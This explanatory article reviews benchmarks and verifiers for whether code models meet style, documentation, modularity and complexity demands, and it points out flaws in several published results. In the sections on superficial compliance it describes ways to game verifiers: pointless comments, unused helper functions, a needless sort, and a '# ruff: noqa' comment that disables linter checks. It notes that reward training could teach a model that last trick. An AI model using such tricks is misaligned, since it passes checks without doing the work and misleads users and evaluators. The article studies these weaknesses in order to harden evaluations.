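The best evidence that a demand is feasible is a program that passes the unit tests and meets the demand. Without one, the evaluator may be asking for something impossible. For example, one of MultiCodeIF's example constraints is constant running time. Some tasks allow this, but no correct program for finding a pair in a list can achieve it, because in the worst case the program has to read the whole list.

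The more demands a task combines, the harder it is to confirm that a program can meet them all. MultiCodeIF includes tasks with up to four constraints, but these draw on only three of the nine categories because, the paper reports, many combinations were incoherent or impossible to verify. For SWE-IF, human reviewers checked the demands for relevance and conflict, which doesn't show that some correct program meets all five demands at their chosen settings. If no such program exists for some tasks, even a perfect model would score below 100%, and readers wouldn't know by how much.

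Evaluators can use model output instead of writing every reference program by hand. If any model they test produces a correct program that meets every demand, the task is feasible. A person then only needs to review the remaining tasks, where the demands may be impossible or just very hard.

### Piloting the set

A pilot tests each demand by comparing a model's results on a sample of tasks with and without it. Zhong and colleagues used a pilot to filter out easy demands. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigCodeBench-Hard and removed any demand the model met more than 90% of the time with no loss of correctness. They reviewed borderline cases by hand.

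A demand was removed only if both conditions held, so it could survive either because the model often failed to meet it or because meeting it made the code less likely to work. This makes sense for comparing models, since a demand that every model meets doesn't help rank them. But the resulting set is harder and more disruptive than the demands users make every day, many of which are probably easy.

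Suppose a model meets 60% of users' demands 98% of the time and the other 40% of demands 75% of the time. It would meet about 89% of everyday demands, but it would score only 75% if the filter removed all the easy ones. The gap widens when each task has several demands. With five independent demands per task, the model would meet all of them on about 55% of everyday tasks but only 24% of benchmark tasks. SWE-IF's scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often users will get what they asked for. The loss of correctness that Zhong and colleagues measured when they added demands has the same limitation, because the filter favored demands that caused such losses.

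Some of the demands that passed the filter don't look difficult. In the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash met 96% of the error-handling demands and 98% of the library demands on practical tasks. The full benchmark used five demands per task and a larger set of tasks, so the conditions were different, but these demands may well have passed the filter because they reduced correctness. For the `pathlib` demand, part of that reduction could have come from tests that replace `open()`, in which case the filter kept it because of a fault in the tests. Chance may also have contributed, since BigCodeBench-Hard has only 148 tasks and one additional failure lowers pass@1 by 0.7 percentage points.

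Using a single model for the pilot also biases the set toward that model's weaknesses. Demands that were hard for Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed in, while some that were easy for it but that other models would have failed may have dropped out. On practical tasks with five demands, it had the lowest average compliance of the seven leading models, at 75.9%. That could be a fair result, since it is smaller than most of the others, but the filter probably lowered its score somewhat. Piloting on several models from different companies would reduce this bias.

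To estimate everyday compliance, an evaluator should keep the easy demands and weight each one by how often users make it. CodeAlignBench comes closer to everyday use because its instructions came from developers, but Mehralian and colleagues sample evenly across instruction types, so its averages don't reflect how often developers asked for each type.

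## Checking style, comments and structure by program

A style verifier parses the program into a syntax tree, extracts the parts that the requirement concerns, applies a rule to them, and returns pass or fail. Most mistakes come from the extraction and the rule, where a small oversight can make the verifier fail code that complies or pass code that doesn't.

### From source code to a verdict

Here is a shortened version of the tree that Python's `ast` module builds from the nested-loop program for finding a pair:

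```text
FunctionDef   name: find_pair    lines 1-6
    arg       numbers
    arg       target
    For       variable: i        line 2
        For   variable: j        line 3
            If                   line 4
                Return           line 5
    Return                       line 6
```

To check naming, a verifier collects names from this tree and compares each one with a pattern:

```python
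import ast, re

CAMEL = re.compile(r"[a-z][a-z0-9]*([A-Z][a-z0-9]*)*")
SNAKE = re.compile(r"[a-z][a-z0-9]*(_[a-z0-9]+)*")

def names_comply(code, pattern):
    names = set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(code)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef):
            names.add(node.name)
        elif isinstance(node, ast.arg):
            names.add(node.arg)
        elif isinstance(node, ast.Name) and isinstance(node.ctx, ast.Store):
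            names.add(node.id)
    return all(pattern.fullmatch(name) for name in names)
```

The three branches collect the names of functions, their arguments, and any variable the program assigns. They skip `range` and `len`, which the program uses but doesn't define. That leaves `find_pair`, `numbers`, `target`, `i` and `j`. Because `find_pair` contains an underscore, the program fails a requirement for camel case and passes one for snake case. Renaming the function to `findPair` reverses both results.

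The other verifiers follow the same steps, shown here in pseudocode:

```text
length(code, max_chars, max_lines):
    fail if any line has max_chars characters or more
    fail if any function has max_lines lines or more
    otherwise pass

function_count(code, wanted):
    pass if the tree has exactly `wanted` functions, otherwise fail

docstrings(code):
    fail if any function lacks a docstring of at least five words
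    otherwise pass

line_comments(code):
    commented = lines that contain a comment
    own_line  = lines that contain a comment and nothing else
    for each statement inside a function, except docstrings and `try`:
        n = the statement's first line
        fail unless n is in commented or n - 1 is in own_line
    otherwise pass
```

The last verifier needs more than the syntax tree, because Python's tree keeps docstrings, which are ordinary strings in the program, but discards comments. In *Carry comments with the AST*, a discussion on Python's issue tracker, Lu (2017) suggested combining `ast` with `tokenize`, a module that splits source code into its smallest pieces, including comments. Both modules record line numbers, so a verifier can match comments from `tokenize` to statements from `ast`. Another option is a concrete syntax tree, which lukasz.langa (2018), a Python core developer,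 recommended because it preserves comments and whitespace. Searching the text for `#` is simpler, but it would mistake part of the string in `color = "#ff0000"` for a comment.

Without the `own_line` condition, a comment at the end of one line would also count for the statement below, so a program with comments on alternate lines would wrongly pass.

The nested loops and the hash-set version get the same verdict on every demand:

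| Demand | Verdict on both | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camel case for function names | Fail | `find_pair` has an underscore |
| Snake case for function names | Pass | `find_pair` fits the pattern |
| Camel case for variable names | Pass | Every variable name is a single word |
| Snake case for variable names | Pass | Every variable name is a single word |
| Lines under 60 characters, functions under 20 lines | Pass | The longest lines have 49 and 42 characters, and the functions have 6 and 7 lines |
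| A docstring for each function | Fail | There are none |
| A comment for each line | Fail | There are none |
| Exactly one function | Pass | Each program has one |
| Exactly two functions | Fail | Each program has one |

The programs differ in speed and memory use, which none of these checks examines.

Other programming languages need other parsers. MultiCodeIF, the benchmark in *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, covers 14 languages and uses Tree-sitter, a parsing tool that supports many of them. It has rule-based checks for 16 of its 27 constraint types, including naming, indentation, brace placement and comment style. A language model checks the other 11, including a style constraint that requires a program to declare its variables at the top of a function.

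### RACE's results

Zheng and colleagues used checks like these in RACE, combining the syntax tree with regular expressions (text patterns like the two above). These are the percentages of programs that complied, whether or not they were correct:

| Demand | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | CodeLlama-34B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake case throughout | 97.0 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 92.1 |
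| Camel case throughout | 90.2 | 89.6 | 94.5 | 4.3 |
| Under 79 characters and 40 lines | 83.5 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 50.0 |
| Under 70 characters and 30 lines | 78.0 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 39.0 |
| Under 60 characters and 20 lines | 49.4 | 74.4 | 92.1 | 36.0 |
| A docstring for each function | 95.7 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 38.4 |
| A comment for each line | 74.4 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 34.1 |

The three stronger models nearly always managed snake case and docstrings, both common in Python, but had more trouble with line comments. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 77.4% of the problems with no added requirement and 50.0% under the tightest length limits, while GPT-4o solved 80.5% in both cases. Zheng and colleagues suggest that length limits hurt correctness because models tend to write code of certain lengths, though this doesn't explain why the two models differed so much.

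To test modularity, RACE asked for one, two or three functions on 180 contest problems. It reports only the share of programs that were correct and had the requested number of functions, which was 59.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 35.2% for GPT-4o and 23.3% for GPT-4o-mini. These scores are low partly because the problems are hard. Dividing each score by the share of programs that were correct under the same demands shows that 87% of Claude's correct programs had the requested number of functions, against 63% of GPT-4o's and 47% of GPT-4o-mini's. A model that always wrote a single function would comply a third of the time, so GPT-4o-mini did only somewhat better.

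These models all date from 2024 or earlier. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, each task came with five VeriCode demands. Seven leading models from 2025 met 74% to 90% of style demands on practical tasks, and 52% to 81% of documentation demands. These demands were different and harder, so the results don't show whether models improved.

Benchmarks from 2026 still use this kind of check for coding agents. *Harness-IF* uses text patterns and syntax trees to check the constraints that can be checked by rule, and *MTAC-IFBench* includes constraints on naming, layout, lines of code and comment length.

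### A separate compliance test for every task

RACE applies a few general verifiers to many problems, while *IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives every task its own compliance test. The IFEvalCode benchmark has 810 questions, each in English and Chinese (1,620 samples), covering Python, Java, C++, C#, TypeScript, JavaScript, PHP and Shell. For each sample, one test runs the code to see if it is correct, and another checks whether it meets all the constraints in the question, such as a naming style or a ban on recursion.

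These are some of the results for English questions, averaged over the eight languages:

| Model | Correct | Compliant |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 21.2% |

Newer models have since replaced all four. Yang and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at following constraints than at writing correct code. The numbers don't quite support this, because a program must meet every constraint to count as compliant. The paper gives the average number of constraints per question as three in the text and five in a table. If a model meets each constraint independently, a score of 22.6% means that it meets 61% of them with three constraints per question, or 74% with five.

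The scores are also low by design, because the six computer science graduates who wrote the questions left out any that half of a group of models could answer correctly.

Some of the lowest scores may come from faulty tests. No model complied with more than 6.8% of the C# questions in either English or Chinese. On the English C# questions, GPT-4.1 got 1.0% right, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a much smaller model, got 18.4%. Qwen3-235B's results are strange too. When it reasoned before answering the Chinese questions, its correctness rose from 27.3% to 31.7%, but its compliance fell from 20.9% to 2.6%. The model may have followed the requirements less often, or the compliance test may have checked something other than the final code. Running a few clearly compliant programs through the tests would help to tell which.

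The published tables contain several other errors:

- In the English results, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama 3.1-70B have identical scores in every language, as do Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning.
- DeepSeek-R1 has the same scores in English and Chinese, and so does Granite-Coder-3B.
- One passage swaps the names of the correctness and compliance tests.
- The listed numbers of questions per language add up to 805 instead of 810. This one is harmless, since the percentages fit 105 Python questions and 103 C# questions, which would make 810.

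Another error affects a main result. Yang and colleagues made ControlledCoder by training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on synthetic examples that passed both kinds of test. They report that this training raised English compliance from 20.7% to 34.2%, but ControlledCoder's scores in the eight languages average 28.6%, and the 20.7% comes from one of the duplicated rows. In the Chinese results, which have neither problem, compliance rose from 22.0% to 28.6%. Training probably helped, but by about half as much as the English figures suggest.

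### Passing without doing what the user wanted

The following program passes the verifiers for camel-case variables, a comment for each line and exactly two functions:

```python
def find_pair(numbers, target):
    for i in range(len(numbers)):  # loop over i
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):  # loop over j
            if numbers[i] + numbers[j] == target:  # if equal
                return numbers[i], numbers[j]  # return them
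    return None  # return None

def helper():
    return None  # return None
```

The user gets little from any of this. This is *superficial compliance*, in which code satisfies the rule without serving the purpose behind it. An evaluator can look for it by keeping a small set of test programs for each verifier, with the verdict that each program should get. These four expose common faults:

| Test program | Demand | Verdict | Better treatment |
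|---|---|---|---|
| A function whose only variable is `total` | Camel case or snake case for variables | Passes both | Count it as no evidence unless some name has two or more words |
| `total = 0  # set total to 0` inside a function | A comment for each line | Passes | Ask a judge whether the comment is useful |
| `find_pair` and a `helper` that it never calls | Exactly two functions | Passes | Count only functions that the main one calls, directly or indirectly |
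| A class with a method named `__init__` | Camel case for functions | Fails | Exempt names that Python itself requires |

A one-word name like `total` fits both styles, so the checker is right to pass it, but the pass doesn't show whether the model followed the requirement. Such names could have a large effect on scores. When Zheng and colleagues tested CodeLlama-34B-Python, 21.3% of its programs complied with a request for camel-case function names and 80.5% with a request for camel-case variable names. The gap probably has more to do with the number of words in the names than with how well the model understood each request, since short exercises often need only variables like `i` and `result`, while function names more often have several words.

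Even if the verifier ignores functions that the program never calls, a model can still pass by calling a helper that returns its input unchanged. The evaluator could add a rule against such helpers, but at some point it is easier to have a judge decide whether the code is divided into functions sensibly.

A comment in the code being checked can turn off a verifier that uses a linter. Ruff, the linter behind most of VeriCode's checks, skips a whole file if it contains the comment `# ruff: noqa`. The code that Zhong and colleagues print for running Ruff doesn't disable this feature, so a program with that comment could pass every Ruff check. There is no sign that any model did this in their tests, but they also propose using the verifiers as a reward for training, and a model could learn to add the comment that way. Running Ruff with the `--ignore-noqa` option would prevent this.

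### Rejecting code that complies

The `__init__` example shows the opposite error, in which the verifier rejects acceptable code. Python looks for a method with exactly that name when it creates an object, so a model can't rename it to suit the user. The naming verifier above would also reject `_`, which Python programmers often use for a loop variable they don't need. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for coding agents, uses the term *instruction–verifier mismatch* for cases like these, where the instruction permits a solution that the verifier rejects, and for verifiers that check something the instruction never specified.

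Wrongful rejections may well be more common than wrongful acceptances. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects that its researchers found while building and auditing a set of verifiers. Of these, 24 rejected valid work and 2 accepted invalid work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the verifiers people use in training, found that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers almost never accepted a wrong answer but on average rejected between 7% and 14% of correct ones, often because of formatting or notation. The likely cause is that whoever writes a check tends to think of one way to comply and overlook others. Neither paper is about coding style, but the same cause applies there.

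Testing a verifier on one compliant program won't reveal that it rejects others if that program has the form the verifier's writer expected. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 verifiers, written by a language model, that wrongly rejected valid solutions. In eight of them, the model had tested its verifier only on the kind of solution the verifier accepted. In the other eight, no valid solution had fully passed the model's own tests, which should have been a warning. The researchers chose these verifiers for close study, so these counts don't measure how common each fault is.

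A good set of test programs therefore includes several that comply in different ways. For the line-comment verifier, one program could have comments at the ends of lines, another could have them above each statement, and a third could mix the two. The set also needs programs that should fail. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows why with a checker of program correctness. The checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs when it checked printed output, 26 when it checked return values, and none after the researchers added hidden tests.

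An evaluator also has to decide what to do with code that doesn't parse, which would crash the naming verifier above. Counting it as a failure on every demand is simple, but then a missing bracket lowers the compliance score as well as the correctness score. Recording such programs separately keeps syntax errors out of the compliance score.

### Could a formatter fix the style afterwards?

A formatter is a program that rewrites the layout of code without changing what it does. Black and Ruff's `format` command are common ones for Python. If a formatter can fix a model's style in a fraction of a second, it may seem pointless to test whether the model gets it right. That depends on the demand:

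| Demand | Can a formatter meet it? |
|---|---|
| Indentation, spacing and quotation marks | Yes |
| Maximum line length | Usually, but it may leave long strings and comments as they are |
| Camel case or snake case | No, though a renaming tool can turn `find_pair` into `findPair` if it also updates all the code that uses the name |
| Maximum function length | No, and wrapping long lines makes functions longer |
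| Number of functions | No |
| Docstrings and comments | No, it can tidy existing ones but not write them |

About a quarter of RACE's readability cases set length limits, and only these cases concern layout. Each one limits the length of functions as well as lines, so the objection applies to only part of that quarter.

*ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work on existing projects, requires new code to pass `ruff format` and `ruff check`. It also asks the agent to avoid vague variable names such as `tmp` or `data`, and to write comments that explain why the code does something rather than what it does. A formatter can't meet these last two requirements. Another language model could try, but then an evaluator would have to test whether that model complied.

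Zheng and colleagues answer the objection by pointing to the correlation between readability and overall code quality, but that correlation comes largely from their scoring. Their better argument is that the test shows whether a model follows instructions. A line limit is useful for this because it is explicit and easy to check, even if a tool could enforce it.

The score therefore measures the model's output, which can differ from the code the user ends up with. If a developer's editor formats every file on saving, an overlong line from the model hardly matters to them, but they still have to write any missing docstring. An evaluator who cares about both can run the verifiers on the model's raw output and again after formatting.

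## Testing demands on speed and memory

The style checks don't require running the code, but testing a demand about speed or memory usually does. The test result then depends on the inputs and the machine as well as the program.

### Growth rates and measured costs

A user who cares about speed or memory can ask for a growth rate (a time or space complexity), such as linear time, or set a limit on measured time or memory, such as two seconds or 50 MB on a given machine with a given input.

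Code can meet a time limit but not a requirement to run in linear time, or the reverse. Suppose each comparison in the nested loops takes 30 nanoseconds, and the hash-set version takes 100 nanoseconds per number. The nested loops are then faster on lists of up to seven numbers, even though they take quadratic time. A linear-time program can still miss a two-second deadline if it handles each number slowly.

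Testing how time or memory use grows with input size makes sense when nobody knows how large the inputs will get or where the code will run, as with a public library function. If a device or deadline sets the limit, it makes sense to measure the actual time or memory used. For example, the owner of a sensor with a few kilobytes of free memory might ask for a program that uses constant extra memory, but a program that always takes one megabyte would meet that requirement and still not fit.

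Programming contests use time limits to rule out programs whose running time grows too quickly with input size. Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, give the example of a problem with up to 300,000 items and a one-second limit. An O(n log n) program needs about 5 million steps, while an O(n²) program needs about 90 billion and runs out of time. The limit separates the two programs because the organisers choose it together with the input size; on a list of 50 items, both would finish almost instantly.

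A demand for a growth rate also has to specify which measure of input size the rate refers to. For example, a full search of a graph takes time proportional to the number of vertices plus the number of edges, which is linear in the number of vertices if the graph has few edges and quadratic if nearly every pair of vertices is connected. A demand on memory should specify whether the input and the printed output count.

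### RACE's normalised index

The 101 efficiency cases in RACE state a growth rate in the prompt, but Zheng and colleagues score the answers by measured cost. Each problem has two reference solutions. One is fast, and the other is slower but light on memory. A program that takes time *T̂* and memory *Ŝ* gets two scores from 0 to 100:

$$NI_T = 100\cdot\text{clip}\left(1-\frac{\hat T-T_{\text{fast}}}{T_{\text{light}}-T_{\text{fast}}}\right), \qquad NI_S = 100\cdot\text{clip}\left(1-\frac{\hat S-S_{\text{fast}}}{S_{\text{fast}}-S_{\text{light}}}\right)$$

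Here *T* is the total running time over all the tests, *S* is the memory use, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Suppose the fast reference takes 2 seconds and 80 MB, the light reference takes 10 seconds and 20 MB, and a candidate takes 4 seconds and 60 MB. The candidate's time score is 100 × (1 − 2/8) = 75, which is reasonable because its time is three quarters of the way from the light reference's time to the fast reference's.

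The memory score is odd. The printed formula gives 1 − (60 − 80)/60, or 1.33, which clips to a score of 100. Any program that uses no more memory than the memory-hungry reference gets full marks. Subtracting the light reference's memory in the numerator, instead of the fast one's, gives 33:

| Candidate's memory | Score as printed | Score with the light reference in the numerator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MB | 100 | 100 |
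| 60 MB | 100 | 33 |
| 80 MB | 100 | 0 |
| 110 MB | 50 | 0 |
| 140 MB | 0 | 0 |

Zheng and colleagues describe the memory score as how closely code approaches the lighter reference, which fits the last column. This suggests that the printed formula is a misprint, but it doesn't establish which formula produced the published scores. Readers should check RACE's released code before relying on those scores, because under the printed formula a high memory score would be very weak evidence of low memory use.

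The time score is unreliable when the two reference times are close together. With references at 2 and 10 seconds, a timing error of 0.2 seconds moves the score by 2.5 points. If the test inputs were so small that the references took 2.0 and 2.2 seconds, the same error could move it by 100 points. A program with the required growth rate can also score badly because each step is slow. With references at 2 and 10 seconds, a linear program that took 9 seconds would score 12.5.

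Among the 28 models, o1-mini had the best time score, 60.3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best memory score, 49.7. Both models date from 2024, and o1-mini's score comes from a random 30% of the cases, or about 30 problems. An average of 60 could mean that 60% of the programs matched the fast reference and the rest scored near zero, or that all of them were somewhat slow.

### How BigO(Bench) measures a growth rate

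Chambon and colleagues, at Meta and the French research institute Inria, test the growth rate directly. Their benchmark asks a model to solve a contest problem in a stated class, such as O(n log n), and then infers the class of the resulting Python program by running it:

1. **Separate the inputs.** Contest programs read one block of text, so a language model writes code that splits it into arguments, such as a list and a target. This worked for 82% of the problems in the source collection.
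2. **Grow the inputs.** Starting from one example, the framework enlarges each argument by itself and then several together, by different methods, to as much as 3,000 times the original size.
3. **Profile the program.** It runs the program on each input in a sandbox, recording running time with one standard Python tool (cProfile) and peak memory with another (tracemalloc). It repeats each measurement ten times.
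4. **Fit curves.** For each candidate class, it finds the curve of that shape that comes closest to the measurements.
5. **Choose a class.** It picks the class with the smallest error, with a preference for simpler classes, and then combines the results from the different ways of growing the input into one worst-case class.

Suppose a program takes 0.1, 0.4 and 1.6 seconds on lists of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 numbers. The curve 0.0000001 × n² passes through all three points. The best straight line through zero fits worse, predicting 0.35, 0.70 and 1.39 seconds, so the program gets the label O(n²).

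Neighbouring complexity classes, such as O(n) and O(n log n), are harder to tell apart. Between a thousand items and a million, n grows a thousandfold and n log n about two thousandfold, so separating them with a fit requires detecting a factor of two across that whole range.

Running the code shows how much time and memory it uses, which is easy to misjudge by reading it. For example, a loop that builds a string one character at a time often takes linear time in CPython, the standard version of Python, because CPython can extend the string in place. A reader might expect quadratic time, since each step seems to copy everything so far. If the loop also keeps a second reference to the string, CPython has to copy it, and the loop does take quadratic time.

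Running the code shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried. The hash-set version would get the label O(n), because randomly grown lists almost never contain numbers that all collide in the set. The nested loops would look fast if every generated list had a matching pair at the start. Chambon and colleagues acknowledge that a measured complexity class is a lower bound on the worst case.

They labelled 1,190,250 human solutions to 3,105 problems this way. For the tests, they chose problems whose solutions fall into more than one class. This gave 311 problems and 640 problem-class pairs for time, and 308 problems and 636 pairs for memory. If the labels are right, every demand can be met, because people have already written a correct program in each class. The prompts tell the model to ignore the contest's limits on input size, because some models had treated the input as bounded and concluded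 that their programs ran in constant time.

### Pass, Best and All

BigO(Bench) counts an attempt as a success only if the program passes the unit tests and falls in the requested class. A model makes 20 attempts for each combination of problem and class. Let *C*(*P*) be the classes for problem *P*, and let *sᵢ*(*P*, *c*) be 1 if the *i*th attempt at class *c* succeeds and 0 otherwise. For a single attempt, the three measures are:

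$$\text{Pass@1} = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{1}{|C(P)|}\sum_{c\in C(P)}\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} s_i(P,c)\right]$$

$$\text{Best@1} = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} s_i(P,c_{\text{best}})\right], \qquad \text{All@1} = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\ \prod_{c\in C(P)} s_i(P,c)\right]$$

Pass@1 averages the success rate over all complexity classes, Best@1 uses only the most efficient class, and All@1 requires the model to succeed at every class in the same round of attempts. Suppose a problem has solutions in O(n) and O(n²), and a model succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts at the first and 5 of 20 at the second. Its Best@1 is 80% and its Pass@1 is 52.5%. Its All@1 can't exceed 25%, and would be about 20% if the successes were independent.

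These are some of the results for time, as percentages:

| Model | Solved with no class stated | Pass@1 | Best@1 | All@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra | 80.0 | 33.5 | 51.8 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1 | 29.2 | 46.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0 | 29.1 | 43.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| Codestral 22B | 23.7 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 1.3 |

Qwen3 had the highest All@1 for time, at 6.5%. For memory, Nemotron-Ultra had the highest Pass@1 (30.4%) and All@1 (5.6%). The revised paper cites work from 2026, but all the models it tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

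Chambon and colleagues contrast DeepSeek-R1's 70% success rate on ordinary problems with its 4.8% on problems that state a complexity class. This exaggerates the gap, because the second figure is All@1, which requires success at every class tested for a problem. The like-for-like figures are 70.1% and 29.2%, which is still a large drop. All@1 is low mainly because it in effect multiplies two success rates. Each problem has about two classes on average, and Qwen3 succeeded 43.5% of the time at the most efficient class and 15.1% at the others. The product is 6.6%, almost exactly Qwen3's All@1.

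Separating correctness from compliance shows that Nemotron-Ultra and Codestral differ mainly in correctness. When asked for a complexity class, Nemotron-Ultra wrote correct programs in 80.0% of its attempts, and 41% of those were in the requested class. Codestral wrote correct programs in only 23.3% of its attempts, and 45% of those complied. This suggests that Nemotron-Ultra's lead in Pass@1 comes largely from solving more problems. Codestral's higher compliance rate doesn't show that it controls complexity better, since it solves only the easier problems, where the requested class may also be easier to achieve.

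One of the four cells, for programs that are wrong but in the requested class, probably includes some programs that crashed. A program that crashes at once takes the same time on every input, so the framework logs it as O(1).

### Asking for slower code

All twelve models in Chambon and colleagues' breakdown of failures did worse when the requested complexity class wasn't the fastest one available. Nemotron-Ultra's success rate fell from 51.8% to 15.6%, but 76.5% of its failures on the slower classes were correct programs in the wrong class. Depending on the model, 61% to 94% of the failed attempts at a slower class ran in a faster class than requested, and 0.4% to 12% ran in a slower one.

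This demand looks easy to meet. Adding the line `sorted(numbers)` at the start of the hash-set program, and ignoring the result, raises its running time from linear to O(n log n) without changing its answers. Chambon and colleagues take the models' failure to make such changes as evidence that the models don't really understand complexity.

Another possible explanation is that the prompts are ambiguous. In mathematics, O(n²) is an upper bound, so a linear-time program is also O(n²), and a model that returns one has arguably done what the prompt asked. Programmers, however, usually mean the tightest bound. Chambon and colleagues write that their prompts explicitly ask for the tightest bound, but in their comparison of prompt wordings, the standard prompts don't, while two of the variants do. They also tried big-Theta, the notation for a tight bound. This raised All@1 on time from 8.3% to 11.7%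 for QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, but made no real difference for Llama 3.3 70B (2.1% and 1.8%). Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most.

Few users would care about these failures, because hardly anyone wants slow code for its own sake. A teacher may want a brute-force solution because students can follow it. The owner of the sensor may accept quadratic time to save memory. Someone testing a complicated fast program may want a simple slow one to compare it with. The needless sort would help none of these users, so passing BigO(Bench) that way would be superficial compliance. The users would do better to ask for what they want, such as a named algorithm or a memory limit, and an evaluator should test that instead.

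Most of the failures would count as successes if an evaluator treated the stated class as an upper limit. When asked for a slower class, Nemotron-Ultra wrote a program in that class 15.6% of the time and a correct program in some other class about 65% of the time. Most of those other programs were probably faster. If so, close to 80% of its attempts would have satisfied a user who wanted a program at least as fast as the stated class.

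Failing to reach the fastest class matters much more. When asked for the fastest class, Nemotron-Ultra wrote a working program in another class in about 28% of its attempts. Those programs pass every unit test, so the people running a service with millions of records could find out only in production that they are too slow. Best@1 is the most useful of the three measures for judging whether a model will deliver fast code on request.

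The slower classes are still useful for checking whether the demand affects what a model writes, because a model that always writes the fastest program it can will do well on Best@1 regardless of the demand. Llama 3.1 70B had a Pass@1 of 12.1% when the prompt didn't mention a class and 14.2% when it did, so the demand seems to have had little effect on what it wrote.

### How far to trust the inferred classes

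Chambon and colleagues compared the framework's labels with a human's on 125 solutions for time and another 125 for memory. The labels matched on 84% of the solutions for time and 82% for memory, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. They also ran the framework 20 times on each of about 10,000 solutions, and its labels were consistent across runs in 91.9% of cases for time and 89.1% for memory.

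When the framework is used to score models, it matters most that it gives the same program the same verdict each time. Chambon and colleagues ran it three times on 12,800 programs written by Gemma 3 27B, and any two runs agreed on about 97% of them. Many of the disagreements were between similar complexity classes, such as O(n) and O(n log n). The framework is much more repeatable than it is accurate, so it tends to make the same errors each time, and more runs won't remove them.

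In an appendix, Chambon and colleagues test whether such errors could change the ranking of models. They corrupted verdicts on generated programs, either at random or by moving them one class up or down. With a target error rate of 3%, at most 2 of the 66 pairs of models changed places, and with 15%, at most 3 did. The ranking was less stable on a different task, in which models name the memory class of existing code. One kind of corruption reversed 9 of the 66 pairs on that task, and the researchers advise reading its ranking with more caution.

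The choice of problems contributed a standard deviation of 1.23 percentage points to Pass@1 on time, compared with 0.07 points from simulated label noise at 3%. Nemotron-Ultra's 4.4-point lead over Qwen3 is large compared with either standard deviation.

However, the simulation corrupts every model's verdicts at the same target rate, so it can't show what happens if the framework gives wrong verdicts on one model's style of code more often than another's. The human check doesn't settle this either, because it covered human solutions left after the researchers filtered out unstable ones, and models' programs aren't filtered this way. The rankings are probably sound where the gaps between models are wide, but the absolute scores are less certain. If 16% of the framework's verdicts were wrong, even a perfect model would score well below 100%.

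### Noise in time and memory measurements

Running time varies from run to run because other processes compete for the machine. Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *COFFE*, cite an earlier finding that two measurements of the same code in the same environment differed by a factor of up to 1.91. In their own tests, repeated timings of the same program had a standard deviation of 2% to 6% of the mean, and the higher values came from collections of short exercises.

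Noise in running time can change the test result when a program's average time is close to the limit. Suppose a program takes 1.95 seconds on average and the user allows 2. If its running times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of the average, a single run exceeds the limit about 30% of the time, while the average of ten independent runs exceeds it about 5% of the time.

The best way to combine repeated runs depends on the demand. Chambon and colleagues keep the fastest of ten runs, because interference almost always slows a program down, so the fastest run is closest to the program's own running time. Their framework was 3.5% more accurate with the fastest run than with the median, and 19% more accurate than with the slowest. For a deadline, the fastest run is too lenient, because the user also has to wait through the interference. A slow but typical run on the user's own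 machine is a fairer test.

Small choices in processing the measurements can matter even more than the noise. The first run in a series includes the Python interpreter's warm-up, so the BigO(Bench) framework sets that point to zero. When Chambon and colleagues turned this step off, only 60.2% of the time-complexity labels stayed the same.

Memory can be as hard to measure as time. The framework was slightly less consistent on memory than on time, and Chambon and colleagues note that tracemalloc may not count all the memory a program uses. The user of a small device needs to know the total for the whole process, including the interpreter, and that total can be much larger than the extra memory that a complexity class describes.

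### Counting instructions

Peng and colleagues avoid most of the timing noise by counting the instructions that the processor executes. They start from a textbook identity:

$$\text{CPU time} = \text{instructions} \times \text{cycles per instruction} \times \text{time per cycle}$$

Interference from other processes can delay a program, but it barely changes how many instructions the program executes. Peng and colleagues ran each reference solution 12 times and dropped the highest and lowest results. The instruction counts varied by 0.003% to 0.005%, about a thousandth as much as the running times. The two measures had a correlation of 0.96 to 1.00, depending on the collection of problems.

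Peng and colleagues treat the other two factors as fixed by the machine. But cycles per instruction also depend on the program, because a program that often waits for data from memory uses more cycles for the same instructions. Instruction counts are therefore good for comparing similar programs on one machine, but they can't show that a program finishes within two seconds, and they don't measure memory use.

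A stable measure is of little use if the inputs are too small to separate efficient programs from inefficient ones. Unit tests mostly have small inputs, and a language model can't easily write out a list of a million numbers, so Peng and colleagues had a model write short pieces of code that generate large inputs. They produced 20 inputs for each problem and kept the five on which programs executed the most instructions. This increased the spread between Llama 3.1's solutions from 19% to 27% of the mean on problems that ask for a single function, but only from 16% to 18% on problems that ask for a whole program.

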